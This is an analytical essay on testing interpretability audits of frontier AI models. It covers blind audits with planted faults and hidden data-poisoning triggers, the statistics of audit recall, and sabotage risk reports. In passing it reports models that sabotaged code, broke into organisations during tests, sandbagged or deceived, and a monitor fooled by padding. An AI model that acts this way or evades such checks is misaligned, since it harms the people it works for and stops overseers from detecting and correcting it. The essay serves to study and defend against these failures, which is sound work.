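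This procedure is of little use unless the features catch nearly all dangerous reasoning, and much of the sketch is about testing whether they do. Researchers would run the whole procedure on three models with planted faults, without using any information about how those models were made. Some of the alarming features would have to be active every time a model misbehaved and inactive in harmless situations, and switching them off would have to stop the misbehaviour. One team would also build models designed to misbehave undetected, and another would have to catch every one.

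The sketch also includes a test for features that the SAEs have missed. Suppose an attacker needs at least 500 training documents to plant a hidden trigger, and an SAE needs about 100 examples of a pattern to learn it. A random quarter of the training data would contain about 125 of the 500 documents, enough for an SAE to learn the trigger. Anthropic expected natural faults to need more examples than a deliberate trigger, so an SAE that could learn the trigger should learn those too. But a random 0.2% of the data would contain only one of the 500 documents on average. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024), a public collection of more than 400 SAEs for small models, used 4 to 16 billion tokens for each SAE, while modern language models train on trillions.

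Anthropic didn't think any of its sketches fully succeeded. For instance, a feature for harmful intent will probably be active when the model writes about Voldemort, and the test models may not resemble a model that goes wrong by itself.

A year later, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) made a complete case for a real model, Claude Opus 4, in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. They concluded that the risk of sabotage was very low but not completely negligible, and avoided claiming that it was below a level set in advance. In February 2026, Anthropic published a similar case for Claude Opus 4.6 and conceded that it didn't understand its models' internal states well enough to reach a definitive assessment by studying the model in isolation. METR (2026), which reviewed this case from outside, lists interpretability alongside simulated scenarios, monitoring of early use and external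 testing. So interpretability had gone from being the foundation of the 2024 sketch to being one source of evidence among several.

Interpretability researchers spent several person-weeks on Opus 4.6. Anthropic thought this work would probably have caught coherent bad goals that were active in many contexts, but did not think it likely to catch faults that appear only in contexts nobody had studied.

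### How many faults an audit has to find

Suppose an audit finds every fault in a blind test. If its true recall is r and the test contains n independent faults, the chance of a perfect score is r multiplied by itself n times. To claim a recall of at least r with 95% confidence, that chance must be 5% or less:

rⁿ ≤ 0.05

| Recall the developer wants to claim | Faults the audit must find, with no misses |
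|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 80% | 14 |
| 90% | 29 |
| 95% | 59 |
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 |

If "most" just means more than half, testing a tool on five faults is enough, provided it finds all five and they are a fair sample of all major faults. Getting a fair sample is much harder than collecting five faults. The AuditBench comparison used 14 behaviours, so even finding all of them would only support a recall of at least about 81%.

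The test would have to be larger than the table suggests, because even good tools sometimes miss a fault. A tool with a true recall of 95% would find all 59 faults only about 5% of the time, and one with 99% recall would do so about 55% of the time. To allow one miss and still claim 95% recall, the developer would need a test with 93 faults.

The faults also have to be independent. AuditBench contains 56 models, but each of the 14 behaviours appears in four of them. If a tool that finds one version always finds the other three, the 56 models are worth only 14. A standard approximation for the cases in between is

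effective number = models ÷ [1 + (versions per behaviour − 1) × correlation]

With a correlation of 0.5 between models with the same behaviour, the 56 models are equivalent to about 22 independent faults (56 ÷ 2.5). To reach the equivalent of 59 at that correlation, researchers would need 148 models with 37 different behaviours. Running the same audit 16 times on each model measures how consistent the auditor is, but adds no new faults.

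By April 2026, Anthropic had described audits of 19 models with planted faults, and the audits had caught 15. That supports a recall of at least 58%. But four of the 19 models came from one experiment on deceptive behaviour and three from one experiment on open sabotage. If each of those groups counts as a single case, the audits caught 10 of 14, which supports a lower bound of only 46%. Whether Anthropic has shown that it can find most planted faults therefore depends on how independent those seven models were. The audits also relied heavily on black-box methods, so they provide little evidence of what interpretability could do without those methods.

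In the most recent of these exercises, the model put bugs into code only after working through several sessions with the same memory file. The audit missed this behaviour. Anthropic's monitoring of models in use detected it, but that is a different safeguard from an audit before release.

A developer also needs healthy models to measure false alarms. To show that the false-positive rate is below 5%, an audit would have to clear 59 of them without a false alarm. Healthy models are hard to find. In the experiment with four deceptive models, Anthropic's reviewers also found concerning behaviour, though less of it, in all four models meant as harmless comparisons.

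### Where the faults would come from

Researchers can plant as many faults as their budget allows, but natural faults turn up only when something goes wrong. After its models broke into real organisations during tests, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release auditing had not warned it of misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for the same behaviour, including a misconfigured security exercise with no permitted solution. That is the right response, but anyone who has read about the fault can no longer be tested blind on it. Anthropic also couldn't identify a single root cause, which makes it harder to decide what an auditor must report to get credit for finding the fault.

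Natural faults are also rarely independent. Successive models from one company share much of their training data and methods, so ten incidents may have only two or three causes. Known faults are also a poor guide to undiscovered ones, because they are the faults people were able to find.

Developers could improve the supply of test models by keeping every version of a model that turned out to have a serious fault and letting outside auditors examine it. The auditors would need to not know about the incident, which is difficult for people who follow the news but possible for AI agents trained before it happened. Developers could also produce faults through realistic training instead of planting them directly. Anthropic did this in its experiment with the four deceptive models, using variants of its normal training process.

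Even a large collection of faults can mislead if the test conditions are too easy. Anthropic uses a version of Claude to read transcripts of internal work and flag misconduct. It caught 90% of a set of difficult test cases, but only 5% when Anthropic added 200,000 harmless tokens before and after each case. A version that reasoned before answering fell from 87% to 32%. Anthropic notes that this test is harsher than real use, where the monitor runs many times over one transcript. A METR employee who spent three weeks attacking the system also found one strategy that it almost never caught, though it did well against most of the others. These are black-box monitors, but a white-box audit could also do well in easy tests and miss faults under harder conditions.

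### The order of the work

The first requirement is an agreed list of faults, because without one nobody can tell whether interpretability has found most of them. The list could start from the behaviours in AuditBench and from Anthropic's February report, which describes eight ways a model could use its position for sabotage, such as poisoning the training data of its successors. But companies haven't agreed on a common list or on how to weigh a catastrophic fault against an annoying one. The list also needs to allow for problems its writers didn't think of. For example, outsiders could write part of it and keep that part secret until the audit is over.

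With a list, researchers could run blind audits on the scale described above. In January 2025, Sharkey and colleagues described checking interpretability methods with planted faults as an open problem in the field, and AuditBench has been a big step forward since then. But the tests go out of date quickly. As of February 2026, Anthropic had not fully repeated its earlier exercises with its newest tools, or with faulty versions of its most capable models, which are the most likely to escape detection.

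Outsiders then have to reproduce the results. Anthropic has released an open copy of the model with the secret objective, so anyone can practise on it, and Google DeepMind's SAEs let academics study small Gemma models. METR, which has seen confidential material from Anthropic, reviewed the part of the February report on automated research and found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. But METR was checking an argument, and replicating a white-box audit would mean running the tools on the frontier model itself, with enough time to try things the company had not.

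The tools also have to be ready when they are needed. Some of the work can carry over between versions of a model. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) trained SAEs on the base version of each Gemma 3 model, then adjusted them for the chat version instead of starting again.

Writing the safety case takes time too. The one for Opus 4 took six months and needed information from hundreds of people, according to Bowman's *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (2025). Anthropic stopped collecting evidence on 20 August and finished the safety case 67 days later (Anthropic, 2025). Opus 4 was the company's most capable model when the work began, but not when the report came out.

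A rule that makes release depend on interpretability findings probably has to come last, because a company is unlikely to promise to stop whenever a finding suggests a problem if it doesn't know how often such findings are wrong. The 2024 sketch contained such a rule, but Anthropic presented it as hypothetical. Nathan Calvin, a critic whose complaints appear in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, wrote that the third version of Anthropic's scaling policy has since dropped the company's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it couldn't give enough assurance about risk. Amodei answered with a list of costly things the company had done for safety, such as delaying Mythos. That is a fair defence of its record, but those steps were voluntary and don't commit the company to delaying future releases.

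A workable rule could bar a company from deploying a model, even internally, until an audit found no serious faults or outsiders confirmed that any serious faults it found were fixed. The audit method would first have to pass the latest blind test. Nobody can set the passing score until those tests exist.

### What the work would cost

The audits themselves would need relatively few people. In the sandbagging audit by Taylor and colleagues, investigators spent 240 person-hours on five models, or 48 hours each. At that rate, auditing 59 faulty and 59 healthy models would take about 5,700 hours, or roughly three person-years. Making the 59 faulty models would take about another five person-years if planting each fault took four person-weeks, which is only a guess.

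By the same calculation, the 299 faults needed to support 99% recall would take about 15 person-years to audit and 25 to plant. At $500,000 per person-year, those 40 person-years would cost $20 million, which is within the "tens of millions of dollars" that Astral Codex Ten roughly estimates went into the field after its early successes. Skilled people are scarcer than the money, and a team of five, the size of Lindsey's in 2025, would need eight years to do the work.

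Computing power could cost more than staff. Google DeepMind (2024) used about 15% as much computing power for the first Gemma Scope as it had to train Gemma 2 9B, one of the models it covers, and saved about 20 pebibytes of activations. For its successor, which covers models of up to 27 billion parameters, Google DeepMind (2025) stored about 110 petabytes and trained more than 1 trillion parameters. At $20 per terabyte per month, storing 110 petabytes would cost $2.2 million a month. If a frontier developer spent $1 billion training a new model and the 15% figure still held, dictionaries like Gemma Scope's would cost $150 million.

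Tools that follow a computation across layers need even more resources. In the simplest design, doubling the number of layers quadruples both the computing power required and the number of parameters. With McDougall and colleagues' method, the computing power only roughly doubles, but the number of parameters still quadruples. They trained the most ambitious version, which covers every layer at once, only for the two smallest of their five models.

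Naming the features is cheap by comparison. Suppose that a model has a billion features, the figure Amodei suggested, and that another model reads or writes 5,000 tokens to label each one, at $2 per million tokens:

1 billion features × 5,000 tokens = 5 trillion tokens

5 trillion tokens × $2 per million tokens = $10 million

Someone would first have to find a billion features, 1,000 times as many as the largest single dictionaries in Gemma Scope 2 contain. But any large AI company could afford to label them.

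Checking the labels is harder. If 99% of them were right, 10 million would still be wrong. Having people check a random 1% of them, at ten minutes each, would take nearly 900 person-years. A sample of a few thousand would be enough to estimate the average accuracy, but it would probably contain none of the labels that matter most, which are those for the handful of features that represent a harmful plan.

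### Letting AI do the research

Most of this is labour, so AI systems that could do it would shorten the schedule. They already do some of it. Anthropic used partly automated agents in its interpretability work on Opus 4.6, and Calvin's list includes Anthropic's figure that Claude now "leads" 26% of the company's AI development tasks. AI agents can also start work as soon as a model is ready, and a company can run thousands of them.

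How much AI can shorten an audit depends on how much of the work still needs people. A 60-day audit might consist of 40 days of routine work and 20 days of people judging what the results mean. If AI did the routine work ten times faster, the audit would take 24 days, which would fit within the average of 38 days between Anthropic's releases. If AI did the routine work instantly, the audit would still take 20 days.

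It's also risky to rely on AI systems to check a model that may be much like them. Anthropic's 2024 sketch deals with this by using a weaker model that shows no worrying ability to sabotage to label the features. But the most subtle features might need a labeller strong enough to deceive people. That labeller would then have to pass its own audit, which would raise the same problem. Anthropic suggested that weaker models might do part of the work and some other method the rest.

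It is also getting harder to tell which models are weak enough to trust. *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (Axios, August 2026) quoted Anthropic as saying it was less confident in its assessment of an unreleased model than in its assessments of earlier ones, because its most concrete tests no longer detected improvements in ability.

People can check AIs that do research in some of the ways they check other models, for example by planting faults in their work and counting how many they report. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic's staff spent tens of hours reading transcripts that Claude had scored, some of them chosen at random. They saw few important misses and no sign that Claude had tampered with the scores. This is good evidence against frequent tampering but poor evidence against rare tampering. If an AI falsified one label in 1,000, a person who checked 300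 random labels would have about a 26% chance of seeing a false one. The person would have to check 2,995 labels to have a 95% chance.

AI systems that do research would probably speed up the early milestones the most. Those milestones involve building test models and running blind audits, and the results can be checked because somebody knows which faults are there. Judgments about a new frontier model can't be checked this way, and a dishonest AI researcher could do the most damage at that stage.

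### Ways to buy time

The other approach is to delay powerful AI, or at least its deployment. Amodei argued in 2025 that well-enforced export controls on chips could give democratic countries a lead of one or two years over China, and that they could use some of that time to get interpretability ready. He expected that without the controls, both sides would reach powerful AI at the same time and competition would make any slowdown essentially impossible.

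If powerful AI would otherwise arrive in early 2028, using a full two-year lead to delay it would push it back to early 2030, just before the 5-to-10-year window in which Amodei expected a reliable scan. The lead helps only if companies in the leading country agree to use it this way, and export controls don't limit competition between them. According to thezvi, OpenAI has stopped supporting the controls.

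Slower development would address that competition directly. Anthropic set a target of 15 January 2027 to publish options for governments that want to influence the speed of AI progress, or to explain why it had decided not to. It worries, with good reason, that automated research could make AI advance faster than safety measures can follow. But a general slowdown would also delay the AI systems that might speed up interpretability research. It would help most if companies paused work on stronger models and used the ones they had for safety research.

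Holding back a public release is a much weaker measure. In August, Anthropic said it had no plans to release its stronger model externally. An analyst complained to Axios that the company had not committed to an internal pause and would probably reach artificial general intelligence first as a result.

Embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with deeper access than ordinary outside testers, could save time without slowing anything down. Outsiders who need 60 days to replicate an audit and can start only at release will finish 60 days after release, but they might finish before it if they can start while the company is still training the model. Anthropic set a target of 15 December 2026 for a proposal on how governments could support such evaluators, which is meant to cover who pays them, what they can see and how they stay independent.

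Public funding could pay for work that companies have little reason to fund themselves, above all a shared collection of faulty models that competitors could also use. Amodei noted that academics can study many parts of interpretability without huge computing resources. But funding alone wouldn't give them access to frontier models, so it would do more good if combined with embedded evaluators.

A good public test would also make regulation easier. In 2025, Amodei opposed any legal requirement to scan models because it wasn't clear what the law should require of companies. He preferred to make them disclose how they used interpretability before a release. If an independent body ran a blind test with a few hundred faults, a law could require a minimum score.

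### What one, three and ten years might allow

The dates in the table are inferred from the figures above, counting from December 2026, and are not a forecast by any of the researchers named here. They assume that companies give outsiders real access and that AI takes over much of the routine work. If either assumption is wrong, the dates would be later.

| Time | What could plausibly exist | What it would support | What would probably still be missing |
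|---|---|---|---|
| One year (end of 2027) | A draft list of faults, a blind test with about 60 independent planted faults, and outsiders running white-box tools on one or two frontier models | A measured recall for planted faults, perhaps above half with black-box and white-box methods together | Enough natural faults to test on, and white-box tools ready for every release |
| Three years (end of 2029) | About 300 planted faults, a few dozen preserved natural ones, and largely automated audits that finish before internal deployment | A high recall for broad, persistent faults in models similar to those tested | Good evidence about rare triggers and about models much more capable than the test models |
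| Five to ten years (end of 2031 to end of 2036) | Regular outside audits with a binding rule for release, and possibly a nearly complete map of some models | Perhaps 95% recall across the listed kinds of fault, including natural ones, which would be close to Amodei's "MRI for AI" | Direct evidence for 99.9% recall, which would take almost 3,000 independent faults without a miss |
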